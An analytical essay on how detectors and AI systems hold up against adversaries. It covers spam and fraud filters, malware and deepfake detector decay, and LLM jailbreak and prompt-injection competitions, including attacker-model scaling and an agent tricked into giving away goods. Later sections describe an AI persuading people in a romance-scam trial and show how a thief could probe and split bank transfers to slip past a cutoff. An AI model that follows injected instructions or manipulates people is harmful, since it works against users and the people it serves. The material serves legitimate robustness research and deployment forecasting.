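Spam filters were an early example of this problem. A common type of filter scored each word by how much more often it appeared in spam than in ordinary mail, then added up the scores. Spammers learned to lower the total by adding words typical of ordinary mail. In *Adversarial Classification*, Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues (2004) modelled this as a game in which a spammer loses 1 point for each added word and gains 20 if the message gets through, so it can be worthwhile to add as many as 20 words.

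Dalvi and colleagues tested spam filters on 481 spam messages and 2,412 legitimate ones from a linguistics mailing list. An ordinary filter missed 94 of the spam messages. After a simulated spammer added the words most typical of legitimate mail, the filter missed all 481. The researchers then built a filter that estimates how likely it is that a spammer altered each incoming message to disguise it. This filter missed 93 spam messages and blocked no legitimate ones, whereas the ordinary filter had blocked two.

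The recovery is less impressive than it looks, because the simulated spammer was still trying to beat the ordinary filter. When the researchers let both sides keep responding, their strategies never stabilized. When spammers overused a word, the filter learned to associate it with spam. The spammers then stopped using it, and after a while the filter treated it as harmless again. The new filter's results alternated between two levels, though it beat an ordinary filter in every round.

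### What a disguise costs

The spammer's 20 words are an example of a more general idea, that people will disguise themselves as long as it's worth the price. Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues (2015), in *Strategic Classification*, assume that everyone knows the detector's rule. A person whose true features are x presents the features y that maximise

f(y) − c(x, y)

Here f(y) is 1 if the detector accepts y and −1 if it rejects it, and c(x, y) is the cost of changing x into y. Turning a rejection into an acceptance is worth 2, so people change x whenever they can get accepted at a cost below 2. One example is a school that admits pupils by the number of books in their parents' home. The number predicts success quite well until parents learn about the rule and buy books nobody reads.

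Suppose a bank's detector flags every transfer over $1,000, a rule that would have caught 90% of past fraud by value. A thief wants to move $3,000, and each transfer costs $5. A single $3,000 transfer would be flagged. Splitting it into four transfers of $750 adds $15 in fees, but all four go through and the thief keeps $2,980. If the thieves behind half of the large transfers learn to do this, the same detector will catch 45% of fraud instead of 90%.

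Lowering the cutoff hardly helps the bank. With a cutoff of $100, the thief needs 30 transfers and still keeps $2,850, while the bank now flags customers buying groceries. Splitting the money stops being profitable only when the cutoff falls to $5.

The bank does better if it makes the disguise expensive, for example by adding up all the transfers that reach the same recipient within a week. *Development of New Methods for Detection and Control of Credit Card Fraud* (2025) argues similarly for judging whole sequences of transactions, because their timing, amounts and locations reveal patterns that a single payment doesn't. To keep each total small, the thief now needs several recipient accounts, each with a believable history. If such an account costs $1,100 and can receive only $1,000 before the bank investigates, every way of splitting the $3,000 loses money. This protection depends on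 the bank closing the accounts quickly. If the thief can use each account for two thefts, it costs $550 per theft, and three transfers of $1,000 leave the thief with $1,335.

Hardt and colleagues prove that a designer can get close to the best possible rule when the cost of changing features has a simple form, in which each set of features has a value and the cost of moving from one set to another is the difference between their values. The rule then uses a stricter threshold to allow for the faking that people would find worth the cost. For costs in general, even approximating the best rule closely is NP-hard, so no efficient method can do it unless P = NP.

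### Predictions that change what they predict

Banks usually respond to new fraud tactics by retraining the detector on recent cases. In *Performative Prediction* (2020), Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues studied when retraining works. They call a prediction performative if acting on it changes the outcome. For example, a bank that considers a borrower risky may charge more interest, which makes the borrower more likely to default.

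They write θ for the settings of a model and D(θ) for the cases that appear once the model is in use. Retraining then means repeatedly choosing

θ(next) = the settings with the lowest average loss on D(θ(current))

where the loss measures how wrong the predictions are. Each new model is the best one for the cases that the last model brought about. If the process reaches a model that retraining leaves unchanged, the bank can stop.

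Whether a repeatedly retrained detector settles depends mainly on how strongly fraudsters respond to it. If their response to each correction calls for another a quarter as large, corrections of 8, 2 and 0.5 soon die out. If each new correction has to be one and a half times as large as the last, the corrections grow from 8 to 12 to 18 and the detector never settles. Perdomo and colleagues prove that retraining converges if the response is weak enough and the loss is smooth and curves steeply enough around its minimum, and that it can fail if any of these conditions doesn't hold. *Performative Prediction* (2023), a later review, covers extensions of the theory, including one in which the population takes time to respond. These extensions also require limits on how strongly people react.

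Fraud may not meet the conditions. Thieves can abandon a method within days of its first failure, which is a strong response, and the spammers and filters of 2004 never reached a stable state.

### How much do real detectors lose?

Many published tests of malware detectors shuffle the samples before dividing them into training and test sets, so a detector may train on apps from 2018 and be tested on apps from 2014. *TESSERACT* (Kan, McFadden and colleagues, 2024) compared this with a realistic test, in which detectors trained on apps from 2014 and were tested only on later ones. The data were 259,230 Android apps from 2014 to 2018, about 10% of them malicious. With shuffling, the training set usually includes at least one app from each malware family in the test set. In the realistic test, some of the later apps came from new families.

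*LAMDA* (Haque, Hossain and colleagues, 2025) extended this kind of test to more than a million Android apps. It trained detectors on apps from 2013 and 2014 and tested them on apps from as late as 2025.

Detectors of deepfakes, which are recordings or pictures of people that AI has generated or altered, have had similar trouble. Researchers often score these detectors with AUC, the chance that a detector rates a random fake as more suspicious than a random real item, so guessing scores 0.5. *Deepfake-Eval-2024* (Chandra, Lee and colleagues, 2025) contains 45 hours of video, 56.5 hours of audio and 1,975 images that people had flagged as possible fakes in 2024. *Performance Decay in Deepfake Detection* (Richings, Leblanc and colleagues, 2025) describes a video detector that was trained on one research collection and tested on the next edition, which used tools about six months newer.

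| Study | Detector and measure | Familiar material | Newer material |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kan and colleagues | Linear malware detector, F1 | 0.85 | 0.47 |
| Kan and colleagues | Neural malware detector, F1 | 0.84 | 0.36 |
| Haque and colleagues | Malware detector built from decision trees, F1 | 0.97 | 0.47 |
| Haque and colleagues | Same detector, share of malware missed | 1.7% | 64.1% |
| Chandra and colleagues | Best open-source video detector, AUC | 0.96 | 0.63 |
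| Richings and colleagues | Video detector, share of fakes caught | 98.7% | 64.2% |

These losses are large, but some of the figures reflect more than decay. Haque and colleagues had fewer malware samples for 2017 and for 2023 to 2025. When malware is rarer, a larger share of the flagged apps are false alarms, so F1 falls even if the detector works as well as before. The share of malware missed doesn't have this problem, but it averages over very uneven years, and F1 partly recovered between 2019 and 2022. The people who flagged items for Chandra and colleagues often couldn't tell whether the items were fake, so the collection is probably harder to classify than a random sample of what circulates online.

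The malware figures may also understate the loss of accuracy. Both malware studies counted an app as malicious if at least four antivirus products flagged it, and as harmless if none did. Malware that fooled every product would therefore count as harmless, and a detector that missed it would be scored as correct.

Banks rarely publish their fraud data, so there is less evidence on payments. *Does Explainability Survive Data Drift?* (2026) tracked a fraud detector over four successive periods and found that its F1 fell from an already low 0.27 to 0.20. Fraud also fell from 3.49% to 3.13% of cases between the second and third periods, but such a small change probably explains little of the decline in F1.

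### Opponents, new tools or ordinary change?

A detector can also lose accuracy without anyone trying to beat it. *Learner-based Concept Drift Detection* (2026) gives the example of electronic payments, where fraudsters invent new methods while honest buyers switch to new mobile wallets. Both changes make old cases less useful for judging new ones, and you can't tell from a falling score which change caused it.

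The type of error a detector makes can hint at whether normal or malicious behaviour has changed. *Spatio-Temporal Attention Graph Neural Network* (2026) describes an anomaly detector for an industrial test facility whose normal operation changed over the years. The detector's false alarms rose, as expected when normal behaviour no longer resembles the training data. In the Android study by Haque and colleagues, false alarms fell from 2.7% to 1.3% while missed malware rose sharply. The detector still recognised honest apps, so its decline came almost entirely from the malware.

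This rules out one explanation but doesn't establish that malware authors were evading detection. Some certainly do. Haque and colleagues mention SoumniBot, malware that tries to make analysis harder by scrambling the file in which an Android app declares its components. But malware also changes because Android changes or because a new gang writes its own code.

In the study by Richings and colleagues, the detector lost accuracy without any evasion. The newer fakes came from a research collection, and nobody made them to fool this detector. About half were talking avatars made from a single picture, a type that the older collection didn't contain. Newness doesn't explain the whole loss. When the researchers reversed the test, a detector trained on the newer collection got only 87% of the older videos right, compared with 99% of its own. Differences between collections can therefore hurt a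 detector whichever collection came first. *The Calibrated Deepfake Trust Score (CDTS)* (2026) also supports caution about blaming newness. Across 21 deepfake generators from 2016 to 2024, it found no significant effect of release date on the reliability of a detector's confidence, after accounting for how well the detector handled each generator.

Dalvi and colleagues came closest to separating the effect of ordinary drift from the effect of an opponent. As a stand-in for drift, they took filters trained on the linguistics mailing list and tested them on a different collection of email. These filters did only marginally worse than filters trained on that collection. An opponent that added words to messages did far more damage, making the ordinary filter useless, but this opponent was simulated and knew the filter's exact scores.

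Perdomo and colleagues' theory suggests a way to test this on a live system. It assumes that a model always produces the same cases, no matter when a bank uses it, so if a bank brought back last year's detector and thieves behaved differently from last year, something other than the detector must have changed. But thieves take time to learn, so a detector left in place will face different fraud in its sixth month than in its first, purely because word has spread.

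A bank could distinguish ordinary drift from fraudsters' responses by training two equally accurate detectors on different features, then letting one block payments while the other only records its predictions. Ordinary drift should reduce the accuracy of both. If the detector that blocks payments loses accuracy much faster, fraudsters are probably responding to it. None of the decay studies above made this comparison.

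These studies may also understate the problem, because the people who made the malware and deepfakes had never encountered the detectors being tested. If they were trying to evade anything, it was other products. Someone who studied one of the tested detectors could probably do much more damage, so the measured decay isn't a measure of how exploitable the detectors are.

### Retraining

Retraining recovers some of the loss. When Chandra and colleagues retrained open-source detectors on part of their 2024 collection, the average AUC rose by 58% for video and 81% for audio, but by only 4.5% for images. One image detector learned to call everything fake. *Revisiting Simple Baselines for In-The-Wild Deepfake Detection* (Castaneda, So-Tang and Gurung, 2025) reports that the same type of detector, retrained with better settings, reached 81% accuracy, up from 63%. That is close to the 82% of the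 best commercial image detector, which suggests that the earlier failure was due more to the tuning than to the method.

The gains were smaller in the fraud study. Retrained models had F1 scores 6.4% to 9.5% higher than the original model's, but their scores kept declining. A model retrained on data from the third period also did better than the original on the first period, so some of the benefit may have come from better rather than more recent data.

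Retraining also takes time. *When to Retrain* (2026) points out that the old model keeps making decisions until the new one is ready. The bank first needs labels, which often arrive only when customers notice that their money is gone. In the meantime, a bank that monitors only overall traffic could easily miss a change in fraud. *Class Weighting versus Amount Conditioning in Credit-Card Fraud Detection* (2026) found that, in a dataset of card payments, the reasons behind a model's scores shifted almost five times as much for fraud cases as for all payments together. The data were simulated, but the problem is general because fraud is a tiny part of the traffic. Some customers therefore have to lose money to a new kind of fraud before the detector can learn to catch it.

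One way to reduce the number of victims is to pay people to invent new tricks before fraudsters use them. *Continuously Evolving Deepfake Detection* (Miyachi and Uys, 2026) describes a competition that pays some participants to generate fakes and others to detect them. Newer versions of the paper's detector raised AUC from 0.842 to 0.902 for images and from 0.864 to 0.936 for video on fakes from generators that an older version had not been trained on. The newer versions may have been trained on fakes from those generators, though, so the test shows the value of recent data more than an ability to detect unfamiliar fakes. Miyachi and Uys were also testing their own company's product.

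How much a retrained detector should forget is a harder question. *FraudFox* (2026) describes a system that combines several fraud detectors and adjusts how much weight it gives each one. In a simulation where a good detector and a useless one suddenly swapped places, the system recovered faster when it gave old data less weight. Missed fraud also fell visibly after the developers added it to a live fraud-prevention system, but a before-and-after comparison can't rule out other causes. Forgetting also makes a detector vulnerable when opponents reuse old tricks, as happened when the spammers' words became useful again because the filter had stopped associating them with spam.

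### Secrecy and slow answers

A bank can also hide its rule, so that fraudsters have to guess it and will sometimes guess wrong and get caught. Theories of strategic classification usually assume that people know the rule, but *Strategic Classification in the Dark* (2021) studies what happens when they have to estimate it from examples.

Hardt and colleagues don't consider secrecy a robust defence, because rules leak and outsiders can often work them out from the detector's decisions. In the transfer example, a thief who knows only that the cutoff is somewhere below $3,000 can try $1,500, then go up or down by half the remaining range each time. Ten tries locate the cutoff to within about $3 and cost $50 in fees, as long as the bank doesn't close the account. Real detectors use many features, but Lowd and Meek's *Adversarial Learning* describes efficient ways to learn enough about linear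 spam filters to get messages past them.

A bank can make this kind of search harder by answering slowly. If it takes a day to approve or refuse each transfer, ten tries take ten days, and the bank has time to notice a pattern. But then everyone's payments take a day. Delaying only the suspicious ones would avoid most of that inconvenience, but the thief could then tell from the delay which payments looked suspicious.

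Secrecy also harms honest people. A customer whose rent payment keeps failing can't fix the problem without knowing what caused it, and may not be able to show that the bank made a mistake. Hardt and colleagues note that the law sometimes requires transparency partly for this reason.

### Signals that are expensive to fake

Fraudsters can know everything about a detection rule and still be unable to profit from it if the features it uses are too hard to imitate. Hardt and colleagues tested this with 7,076 short reviews from a Brazilian website, half of them spam. They assumed that spammers could easily change the number of words but would find it hard to give up links and phone numbers, because spam may have no purpose without them. A classifier designed around these assumptions beat a standard one even when spammers gamed it only a little and the assumptions were partly wrong. The researchers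 simulated the spammers' responses, so the result depends on real spammers finding roughly the same changes easy or hard.

Malware detection offers a more realistic case. A malware author can easily rearrange an app's code, but the app must still do something harmful to be useful to a criminal. *Moirae* (2026) uses AI agents to run each app and watch what it does. Its accuracy stayed between about 87% and 92% on apps from 2017 to 2021, while that of a detector trained on code from 2011 to 2016 fell from 92.5% to 61.5%. The comparison favors the agents a little, since their language models probably learned from text written after 2021. *Moirae* still missed about 23% of the malware from 2021. Some malicious apps act only under certain conditions, so they may do nothing harmful during the test.

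Making any of these detectors stricter also makes it wrongly flag more honest people. Dalvi and colleagues varied the penalty for blocking a legitimate email. When they treated that mistake as 10 times as bad as letting spam through, their improved filter missed 93 spam messages, and at 1,000 times as bad it missed 164. Deepfake detection has a much steeper trade-off. Miyachi and Uys report a respectable AUC of 0.822 for their video detector on the 2024 collection, but it catches only 24% of the fakes when limited to wrongly flagging 1% of real videos.

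Expensive signals are also harder for some people to acquire than for others. *The Disparate Effects of Strategic Manipulation* (2018) gives the example of American college admission tests, for which wealthier families can buy more preparation. A bank that trusts accounts with a long history will stop some thieves, but it will also hold up payments by honest students and recent immigrants, who can't afford to buy a longer history.

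## When does a high benchmark score carry over to opponents?

Some systems with high scores have also done well against people trying to beat them. Libratus held up against poker professionals, for example, but KataGo and the shop agent Claudius both had weaknesses that people learned to exploit. The argument that a score will overstate performance against opponents has five premises:

1. The benchmark samples its cases without letting an opponent choose them.
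2. The system has weaknesses that this sampling misses.
3. Opponents can find those weaknesses.
4. Opponents have a reason to look for them.
5. Nobody repairs the system first.

If any of these is false for a particular deployment, the score may carry over.

### What a sample leaves out

In attack competitions, unlike most benchmarks, opponents choose the test inputs. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes one in which 464 people competed for $40,000 by making about 272,000 attempts to attack 13 AI models with prompt injections. A model's score in this contest already reflects opponents' choices, so it should carry over at least to opponents no more determined than the contestants.

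The lack of an opponent in the test also doesn't matter if the system won't face one in deployment. A program that reads X-rays will meet difficult cases, but nobody chooses them to exploit its weaknesses.

A plain test can help predict which models will do better against opponents. Pal (2026), in *Jailbreaks Are Global or Regional?*, gave twelve models 400 harmful requests, first plainly and then inside published jailbreaks, which are prompts written to make a model break its developer's rules. The jailbreaks multiplied each model's odds of complying by between 6 and 18, but the models ranked in almost the same order on both tests, with a rank correlation of 0.96. The plain test would have identified the safer models but badly understated how often they fail against jailbreaks. However, these jailbreaks were fixed, and the order can change when attackers revise their attempts, as it did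 for the web agents in *BrowseSafe++*.

Random sampling can miss rare weaknesses. A system that passes 1,000 random cases could still fail on about 0.3% of all such cases, and an opponent needs to find only one of them. In the competition, attackers failed in 99.5% of their attempts against Claude Opus 4.5, but they broke it at least once in 13 of 37 scenarios.

The second premise is false if someone can check every case or impose a limit that doesn't depend on the model's judgment. If a bank's software caps an agent's transfers at $50, no attacker can talk the agent into sending $5,000. The premise would also be false if capable systems stopped having weaknesses worth exploiting, and there is now a fair amount of evidence on whether they do.

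### Are larger models harder to fool?

Pal found that attack success fell steeply as model size increased. Size is measured in billions of parameters (B), the adjustable numbers inside a model. Nguyen, Guo and colleagues (2026) tested 19 models with a fixed set of prompt injections in *INFUSE* and got a less consistent result.

| Study | Model family | Attack success, from smaller to larger models |
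|---|---|---|
| Pal | Qwen2.5 | 70.8% (0.5B), 51.2% (7B), 12.6% (72B) |
| Pal | Llama | 65.6% (1B), 53.8% (3B), 17.4% (70B) |
| Nguyen and colleagues | Llama | 29.9% (3B), 22.0% (8B) |
| Nguyen and colleagues | Gemma | 18.7% (12B), 13.8% (27B) |
| Nguyen and colleagues | Qwen2.5 | 20.9% (14B), 25.7% (32B) |

Pal ran the small models in compressed form on a single graphics chip and reached the large ones through online services, so size may not explain the whole difference. There were also exceptions. The jailbreaks worked less often on Phi-3.5-mini, which has 3.8 billion parameters, than on Mixtral, which has 47 billion (25.4% versus 41.0%).

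*Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness* (Howe, McKenzie and colleagues, 2024) helps to explain why size matters in some tests and not others. Size seems to make safety training work better, and to help much less without it. The researchers turned models of many sizes into classifiers with no safety training. When the task was to judge film reviews, attacks succeeded almost every time against the smallest model and less than 20% of the time against the largest. When the task was to detect spam, making the model more than fifty times larger made it easier to attack. But chat models with safety training became steadily more robust with size, and larger models needed fewer examples of an attack to learn to resist it.

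Across models from different companies, the link between capability and robustness is weak. Dziemian and colleagues found a correlation of −0.31 between attack success and scores on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions. Nguyen and colleagues found −0.28 with MMLU-Pro, a broad multiple-choice exam. The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* used data from another competition and found that capability accounted for 9.7% of the variation in robustness. The two correlations imply about the same share, 8% to 10%. The first study covered only 13 models, so the true correlation could be anywhere from about −0.74 to +0.29, but it would be odd for a strong relationship to appear weak under three different sets of attacks.

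Greater capability can even help the attacker, and a weak model may look safe because it can't do what the attacker wants. In tests by Nguyen and colleagues, injections succeeded 26.3% of the time against GPT-5 and 8.4% against the much smaller GPT-5-Nano. GPT-5 often treated the planted instructions as part of the job and carried them out alongside the user's task, which it completed in 94.3% of the attacked runs. *Benchmarking the Robustness of Agentic Systems to Adversarially-Induced Harms* (2025) also found that models that wrote better plans, articles and code were more likely to take harmful actions under attack.

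### Does thinking longer help?

In *Trading Inference-Time Compute for Adversarial Robustness*, Zaremba, Nitishinskaya and colleagues (2025) tested whether two early OpenAI reasoning models resisted attacks better when they reasoned for longer. In one test, the model had to solve an arithmetic problem while an inserted message tried to make it answer 42. On tasks like this, where the right behaviour was clear, more reasoning often pushed the attacker's success rate towards zero, even though the models had no special training against the attacks. It didn't do so for harmful requests, where attackers could often find a wording that didn't clearly break the rules.

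*Does More Inference-Time Compute Really Help Robustness?* (Wu, Xiang and colleagues, 2025) repeated the comparison on twelve open models and found a similar pattern. *Climbing the Hill* (Yin, Jin and colleagues, 2026) then varied the reasoning effort of a much newer model, GPT-5.6-Terra, against an attacker trained for the purpose.

| Model | Attack | Resisted with less reasoning | Resisted with more |
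|---|---|---|---|
| QwQ-32B | Fixed injections | About 35% | About 75% |
| QwQ-32B | Fixed attempts to extract a secret | About 60% | About 80% |
| Qwen3-8B | Harmful requests | About 70% | About 70% |
| Kimi K2 | Replayed injections from the competition | 65% | 70% |
| GPT-5.6-Terra | Trained attacker, ten tries | 51.6% | 56.4% |

The large gains were against fixed attacks, while the gain against the trained attacker was under five points. This difference is suggestive, but the rows aren't directly comparable. QwQ-32B went from 100 tokens of reasoning (a token is roughly a short word) to 16,000, while even the low setting on GPT-5.6-Terra may allow a lot of reasoning. QwQ-32B was also explicitly instructed to ignore other instructions in the data, so it had a clear rule to apply.

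*Get RICH or Die Scaling* (2025) found that, in models that read images, extra reasoning helped most when the model was already robust. It hypothesizes that reasoning helps more when the attack resembles the training data. If so, an attacker who searches for unfamiliar attacks will also find those against which extra reasoning helps least.

Longer reasoning can also make a model less secure if the attacker can read it. Wu and colleagues counted how often the reasoning contained what the attacker wanted. By that measure, one model's resistance to injections fell from about 90% to below 20% as its reasoning grew longer. The harm depends on the attack. A thief can use a password that appears in the reasoning, but a planted instruction that the model considers and rejects may do nothing.

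### Do attackers improve as fast as defenders?

On one view, robustness follows capability with a lag. New models come out with obvious weaknesses, which developers fix as they learn to use the models' new abilities for defence. The best evidence comes from AISI's experts, who tested two leading systems released six months apart. They looked for a universal jailbreak, meaning one that works across many harmful requests, for questions about biological misuse. Finding one took 10 minutes on the earlier system and more than 7 hours on the later one.

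On the other view, attackers gain as much from progress as defenders do. Panfilov, Kassianik and colleagues (2025), in *Capability-Based Scaling Trends for LLM-Based Red-Teaming*, tested more than 600 pairings of an attacking model with a target. More capable models were both better attackers and harder targets. The researchers summarise the typical relationship with a formula:

logit(attack success) = 1.73 × [logit(a) − logit(t)] − 0.79

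Here a and t are the attacker's and target's scores on MMLU-Pro, and logit(p) is the logarithm of p/(1 − p). Attack success is the share of harmful requests for which at least one of up to 25 tries works. An attacker that scores 62% will succeed about 5% of the time against a target that scores 85%. If they swap roles, the success rate is about 80%. If their scores are equal, the rate is 31% whether those scores are low or high, so progress that both sides share doesn't change it.

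By this formula, human attackers will become less effective as models overtake them. But the formula measures attacking skill with a general exam, and Panfilov and colleagues acknowledge that special training could make a weak model a much stronger attacker. Yin and colleagues did this with a model of only 4 billion parameters, which succeeded within ten tries in 45.0% of cases against GPT-5.6-Terra at medium effort. Attackers trained with earlier methods never succeeded against it. As in Go, the attacker didn't have to be better than its target at anything else.

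Howe and colleagues compared how much computation attack and defence require. For every model size they tested, when the defender doubled the computation used for retraining, the attacker could keep the same success rate by less than doubling its own. Larger models took more computation to attack, though, and if that trend continued, defence would eventually require less computation than attack.

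The lag view therefore seems right about attackers who keep using the same methods, but wrong about those who improve them. AISI also attributes the rise from 10 minutes to 7 hours mainly to the effort developers put into defences, such as separate programs that watch for harmful answers. In *State of Jailbreaks*, Davies (2025), who works on these tests at AISI, reports that one model took about 5 hours to break on biological misuse but only about 10 minutes on other harmful topics. If intelligence alone were protecting the model, that gap should be much smaller. Davies adds that his team's attacks have become more sophisticated each time the defences improved.

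### Can opponents find the weakness, and is it worth their while?

An opponent who can't probe a system may never find its weakness. The competition made finding one easier, because contestants saw the whole conversation in advance and knew exactly which action they had to trigger, so Dziemian and colleagues treat the contestants' success rates as an upper bound for attacks of this kind. Feedback also matters. In *Adaptive Adversaries*, attackers with no record of their earlier attempts won none of 36 contests.

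Attackers with access and feedback showed little sign of running out of ideas. Successful attacks in the competition rose roughly in line with attempts, even against the most robust models. A long run of failures is also weak evidence of safety if every attempt used the same method, as the earlier attackers' lack of any success against GPT-5.6-Terra shows.

For an attacker who wants money, looking for a weakness makes sense if

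n × g > c

where c is the cost of finding it, g is the gain from each use, and n is the number of uses before someone puts a stop to it. Suppose a shop's chatbot can be tricked into issuing a $5 voucher, and finding the trick takes seven hours of work at $100 an hour. The attacker needs more than 140 vouchers to make a profit. If the shop notices after 50, the trick isn't worth finding. If it takes only ten minutes to find, four vouchers are enough.

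Small stakes don't always protect a system, because some people attack for fun. Anthropic employees persuaded an AI to give them tungsten cubes, and journalists forged board minutes to get free snacks. Both groups probably spent time worth far more than the goods.

### Fixing it first

A fast repair lowers n, and some repairs take very little work. In *Adaptive Adversaries*, Jain and colleagues added one paragraph to the defending models' instructions, telling them to trust the original task over later additions that contradict it. Across six scenarios, attackers' wins fell from 110 of 270 contests to 70. Attackers used forged scores to get a conference paper accepted in 13 of 45 attempts before the change and in none after it, but they extracted a password in 18 of 45 attempts both before and after.

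An operator can rely on repair only if they notice the attack, can change the system, and find a fix that also covers the attacker's next variation. In Go, finding such a fix was the hard part. For models with downloadable weights, changing the system can be a problem too. AISI points out that developers can't patch copies running on other people's computers, and that users can cheaply remove the training that makes a model refuse harmful requests.

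### People fall for tricks too

An AI system that opponents can exploit may still be better than the person it replaced. If criminals succeed in 1% of their attempts against a payments agent and 3% against a clerk, the bank is better off with the agent, even though 1% looks bad next to a benchmark score of 99.9%.

People are exploitable too. In a romance-scam trial described in *Love, Lies, and Language Models* (2025), participants exchanged messages with both an AI and a human operator who had the same instructions, and 46% did what the AI asked. This doesn't show that people are worse than an agent with a 5% or 10% failure rate on injection tests, because the tricks are different and so is the time the attacker spends on each victim. A fair comparison would present a clerk and an agent with the same forged invoice or the same persuasive stranger, and let both check the story.

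Go comes close to a comparison of people and programs against the same opponent, because the adversary that beat KataGo lost to human amateurs. A person's weaknesses can therefore differ from those of the program that replaces them. Criminals have long experience of deceiving clerks, but a new AI agent may resist all their usual methods and still be deceived by something that would not fool any clerk.

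### When the AI does the persuading

In the romance-scam trial, the AI was the one adapting to its target, so a fixed test could understate its ability. Participants trusted the AI more than the human operator and complied with it substantially more often. The AI made glaring mistakes, such as forgetting a participant's name or introducing itself twice, but recovered easily. The paper suggests it succeeded by coming across as a caring, attentive listener.

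That kind of skill depends on what the other person says. A test that scores a model on one persuasive message would miss it, as would a psychology exam. In *Adaptive Adversaries*, whose targets were models rather than people, almost all of the attackers' wins came after the first round.

Scores on fixed questions can still indicate which model is likely to be more persuasive, though not how many people will hand over their savings. Panfilov and colleagues found that a model's MMLU-Pro score predicted its average success as an attacker very well, and that scores in subjects such as psychology and philosophy predicted it better than scores in science and technology.

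### One trick, many copies

Suppose a company employs 1,000 clerks and a certain trick has a 1% chance of fooling each of them. On average it fools ten, and it almost never fools more than about twenty. If the company replaces them with 1,000 identical copies of an AI agent, the average may still be ten, but the trick might work on all of them or on none. The standard deviation of the number fooled is

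√( N p (1 − p) [1 + (N − 1) r] )

where N is the number of clerks or copies, p is the chance of fooling each one, and r is the correlation between their failures. With N = 1,000 and p = 1%, it is about 3 if they fail independently, 32 if r is 0.1, and 99 if they all fail together.

An attacker who learns can also raise the average. Suppose each new trick has a 1% chance of working and the attacker can keep trying. Fooling all 1,000 clerks, one at a time, would take about 100,000 attempts. With identical copies, the attacker needs about 100 attempts to find a trick that works and then one for each remaining copy, or roughly 1,100. Real copies don't always respond the same way, but if a successful trick works 67% of the time when repeated, as the replayed attacks in *Adaptive Adversaries* did, the total rises to only about 1,600.

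This exaggerates the contrast, because people's mistakes aren't independent either. Scammers reuse scripts since many people fall for the same story. But people also warn each other, and a clerk who has been fooled once is harder to fool the same way again.

Using several different models reduces the correlation but doesn't remove it. In the competition, one group of 63 nearly identical attacks worked on nine models and in 21 scenarios. When Dziemian and colleagues replayed successful attacks on other models, the 44 that had beaten Claude Opus 4.5 worked between 44% and 81% of the time, depending on the model. None of the replayed attacks that had beaten Qwen3 VL, one of the weaker models, worked on Opus 4.5. The attacker that Yin and colleagues trained against GPT-5.6-Terra also succeeded against six models it had never trained on. It beat one of them, GPT-6-Luna, within ten tries in 47.3%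 of cases. If a company adds a second model as a backup, attacks that beat its best model may also beat the backup.

One advantage of identical copies is that a single repair reaches all of them. A developer that hosts its own model can change every copy overnight, while a bank that discovers a new trick has to retrain its clerks, who may forget what they were taught.

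## How should a forecast of deployment impact discount a benchmark score?

The simplest forecast multiplies a system's benchmark score by the number of cases it will handle and the value of each success. That works if all failures do about the same harm and nobody is trying to cause them. If some cases come from opponents, the forecast needs an *opponent discount*, which lowers the benchmark score to account for them. To calculate it, a forecaster estimates the share of cases that involve an opponent, how well the system does in those cases, and how much harm each failure does. All of these can change once opponents learn how the system behaves.

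### A refund desk

Suppose a shop lets an AI agent decide 1,000 refund requests. The agent scored 95% on a benchmark of honest requests, and each honest request it handles correctly saves the shop $5 in staff time. The simple forecast is a saving of 1,000 × 95% × $5, or $4,750.

But 2% of the requests are fraudulent. The agent catches 40% of those, and each one it misses costs the shop $400. Out of 1,000 requests, it handles 931 of the 980 honest ones correctly, which saves $4,655, and misses 12 of the 20 fraudulent ones, which costs $4,800. The shop loses $145 even though the agent got 93.9% of the requests right. If the share of fraud doubles to 4%, the agent still gets 92.8% right, but the shop loses $5,040.

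In general,

net value = N × [(1 − q) × a × g − q × (1 − s) × L]

where N is the number of cases and q is the share that involve an opponent. The system succeeds in a share a of the ordinary cases, gaining g each time, and in a share s of the cases with an opponent, losing L each time it fails. The net value is zero when

q = a × g / [a × g + (1 − s) × L]

which is about 1.9% for the refund desk. A better score on honest requests would hardly help. If the agent handled every one of them correctly, the shop would gain another $245, which is less than it loses on a single missed fraud.

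The example assumes that clerks would have caught every fraud. If they would have missed 5 of the 20, the agent adds only $2,800 to the shop's fraud losses, and the shop comes out $1,855 ahead. The example also ignores the cost of wrongly refusing an honest customer, who may not come back.

### Estimating the inputs

The shop's records will understate q, because unnoticed fraud is listed in them as honest. Checking a random sample of approved refunds helps, but the sample has to be large. If the agent approved 931 honest refunds and 12 fraudulent ones, a random check of 100 approvals would miss all 12 frauds about a quarter of the time.

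Performance against fraudsters is also hard to measure in a small trial. If the agent catches 8 of 20 frauds, its true catch rate could be from about 22% to 61%. At the low end, the shop would lose about $1,600 per 1,000 requests, and at the high end it would make about $1,500. The same trial would measure the agent's overall success rate to within about 1.5 percentage points, but the shop still wouldn't know whether the agent would make or lose money.

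Benchmarks also struggle to measure rare failures. METR notes that some tasks need a success rate of at least 98% to be worth automating, because mistakes are serious and hard to spot. But measuring performance at 99% reliability would take about 300 very different tasks of each length, with far fewer than 1% broken or wrongly scored.

Then the inputs change. An easy target attracts more fraudsters, so q rises. They share the stories that work, which lowers s, and they may ask for larger refunds, which raises L. The shop can respond too, for example by sending every refund above $50 to a clerk.

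| Situation | Share of fraud | Fraud caught | Loss per miss | Requests handled correctly | Result for the shop |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No fraud | 0% | – | – | 95.0% | +$4,750 |
| At launch | 2% | 40% | $400 | 93.9% | −$145 |
| Word spreads | 4% | 40% | $400 | 92.8% | −$5,040 |
| Fraudsters improve their stories | 4% | 20% | $400 | 92.0% | −$8,240 |
| Shop adds the $50 limit | 4% | 20% | $50 | 91.7% | +$2,504 |

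The last row assumes that a tenth of honest requests exceed the limit and that every fraudster now asks for exactly $50. The agent is least accurate in that row but makes the shop more money than in any other row with fraud. With the limit in place, fraud could rise to nearly 10% of requests before the shop lost money.

### The gaps researchers have measured

A forecaster with no test results for a particular deployment might hope to borrow a typical gap from other fields.

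| Domain and study | Opponent | Access | Effort | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Go (Wang and colleagues) | Program trained to beat KataGo | Unlimited queries to a private copy | 14% of the computation used to train KataGo | Won 97.3% of games against a superhuman engine |
| Poker (Lisý and Bowling) | Simple attacking program | The victim's full strategy | A short calculation for each decision | Won over four times what a player loses by always folding |
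| Language-model agents (*Adaptive Adversaries*) | Another language model | Every reply and score | 15 rounds | Attack success rose from 0–1% of contests in round one to 7.9–16.8% |
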